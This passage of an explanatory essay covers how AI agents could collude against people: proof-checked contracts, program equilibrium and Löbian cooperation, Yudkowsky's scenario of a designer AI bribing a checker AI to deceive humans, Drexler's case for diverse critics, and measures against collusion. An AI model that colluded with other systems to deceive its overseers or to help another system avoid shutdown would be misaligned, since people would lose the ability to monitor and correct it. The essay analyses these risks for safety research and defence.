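Ciliberto and colleagues have designed a system for such promises, to protect people who hire AI agents. The two sides write a contract in a formal language. Before the agent takes any action the contract covers, such as making a payment, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action follows the terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

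In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that it meets the minimum. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets only 5. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. The operator of an online guarantee market could steal the deposits, whereas both sides can check the Airlock's software before they sign.

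AI systems could in principle use something similar to collude against people. They would need to route every action that mattered through a computer that people could not inspect or switch off. They would also have to define the deal exactly, which is fairly easy for a payment but very hard for a promise to help another system avoid being shut down.

### Programs that read each other

Another way to make a promise believable is to let the other side read the program that will carry it out. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that makes their decision for them and can read the other players' programs before it acts. The programs are in a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs.

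Take the two drug sellers who deal only once. If they choose for themselves, both undercut, because undercutting earns more whatever the other does (80 instead of 50, or 30 instead of 10). Now suppose each submits a program. The second seller's program keeps the price up if the first seller's program is identical to it, and undercuts otherwise. The first seller has these options:

| First seller's program | What happens | First seller's profit |
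|---|---|---|
| Identical to the second seller's | Both keep their prices up | 50 |
| Always undercut | Both undercut | 30 |
| Always keep the price up | Only the second seller undercuts | 10 |

Any program that differs from the second seller's earns the first seller at most 30, so the first seller does best to submit an identical one, and the same holds for the second seller. The sellers cooperate in a single deal, even with no future deals to lose, because cheating is punished in the same round.

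Tennenholtz proved more generally that, with any number of players, programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if all the others tried to minimize his payoff. Some of these are very unequal, so the players would still have to settle on an outcome. Two programs that always undercut are also in equilibrium, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the players will choose the better pair.

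The identical-program rule is also fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a harmless comment to one program's code would make the other program defect. To avoid this problem, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studied programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate.

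Two of these programs will cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this, so it can prove X, and both programs find that proof and cooperate. Critch extended the argument to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

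### Why neural networks don't qualify yet

Large neural networks don't meet these assumptions. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from those numbers that a large model will keep a promise. One model usually can't see another's numbers anyway. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that an agent may only be able to question another model, or may know only that both belong to the same family.

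Two identical models may act differently because their instructions and saved notes also affect what they do, so a full inspection would have to cover the model, its instructions and its notes. The agents would also need to know that the program they inspected is the one that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the problems with this approach.

Partial knowledge may be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation, and they also cooperated more in a simulated evolution where successful programs spread. The experiments used a fixed set of programs and no neural networks, so they provide little evidence about how much two language models would need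 to know.

Language models could also avoid the problem by writing a short program and letting it act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well 12 models could read such programs by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled.

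That accuracy is high enough to be useful but risky for a conspiracy to rely on. If a model had to judge nine partners and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only about 32% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but predicting how a program treats a friendly partner is easier than proving that it will never cheat. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play against each other, the models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

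More transparency can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions research showing that being able to simulate other agents can leave everyone worse off by making new threats possible.

### Yudkowsky and Drexler on AI collusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks sufficiently capable AI systems would solve these problems. He has long argued that such systems are likely to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals (a superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human). He expects them to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity" because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join their agreement.

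On this view, using AI systems to check each other eventually stops working. In Yudkowsky's example, one system designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples. A second system checks the designs and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, both systems achieve more of their goals by deceiving the humans. This works even if the designer has no information about the checker's goal.

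The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that it is a mistake to picture advanced AI as a group of unified agents facing humanity. He thinks people could instead divide a large task among many specialised systems. Some would compete to propose plans, others would look for flaws, and humans would choose between the plans.

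Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. It also helps if the plan can succeed even when some of them refuse. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems with conflicting objectives, limiting communication between them and giving each one only the information its task requires. Systems that treat every problem as new can't reward or punish each other for past behavior. Drexler adds that developers have good reasons to do most of this anyway, since competition and independent criticism improve the answers.

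Suppose each of ten critics independently has a 10% chance of exposing a deceptive plan. The chance that none of them does is about 35%, and with 50 critics it is about 0.5%. But if the critics are copies that always make the same choice, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. A firm that runs all its critics on one model to save money would lose most of the protection.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree mainly about whether highly capable critics would still act independently. Yudkowsky argues that each would see the benefit of a deal and find a way to join it. His example requires the checker to verify the designer's commitment. He says human-level intelligences cannot do this, so the limits of today's models are not evidence against him. But he has not shown that more capable systems could do so through the restricted channels Drexler proposes. Drexler's argument depends on developers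 building systems his way and keeping them that way.

The Hugging Face attack did not test Drexler's proposal, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they shared a message board, and the attack could go ahead without the agents that stayed out. The attack does show that having many agents is little protection by itself.

### Human measures against collusion

Idowu and colleagues surveyed measures people use against collusion and proposed versions for AI agents. Some of these versions depend on the agent caring about penalties, while others change what it learns or can do.

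| Measure | Version for AI agents | Does the agent have to care about penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Lower rewards for collusion during training | No, because training changes its behaviour |
| Fines | A threatened penalty after training | Yes |
| Exclusion | Removing its tools, its messages or its access to the market | Only if the aim is to deter it beforehand |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first agent to report | Yes, and it must recognise that it is colluding |
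| Monitoring | Saved records and random audits | Not for detection, but yes for deterrence |
| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed information or a mix of different models | No |

One study in the survey, by Chica and colleagues, trained simple pricing programs in a simulated market, with a penalty built into their learning for any price above the market average. As the researchers raised the penalty, collusion fell almost to zero. The penalty directly lowered the value the programs learned to attach to high prices, so it did not depend on fear. An agent that has finished training must instead read about a penalty and decide to avoid it. The many fines in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that this is less reliable.

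A leniency programme that rewards confessions requires an agent to know it is colluding. A pricing agent may have learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion, and such a programme could not work on it. Agents could also file false reports against competitors, and a report from a neural network may be harder to check than a firm's emails. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that could work even on agents that don't know they are colluding, as long as they respond to profit. The platform would protect the first agent to break a cartel by making up the revenue it lost if the others cut their prices to punish it. In theory, each agent would then hurry to cut its price first, and the platform would never have to pay.

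Market design is more promising for agents whose motives nobody understands. Hiding each agent's recent prices from the others makes it harder for them to detect and punish a price cut. Using different models makes them less likely to settle on the same price without communicating. But hiding prices would not stop two agents that each charge twice their costs, since neither bases its price on the other's. It can also hinder useful cooperation.

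Some of these measures conflict. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so they can't form lasting partnerships, but a platform can't ban a repeat offender it doesn't recognise. The platform could hide identities from the other agents while keeping its own record, though a developer could still return with a slightly altered model. Fining the firm that runs the agent avoids this problem because the firm has money to lose and can't easily replace itself. But the firm may not have intended the collusion or known about it.
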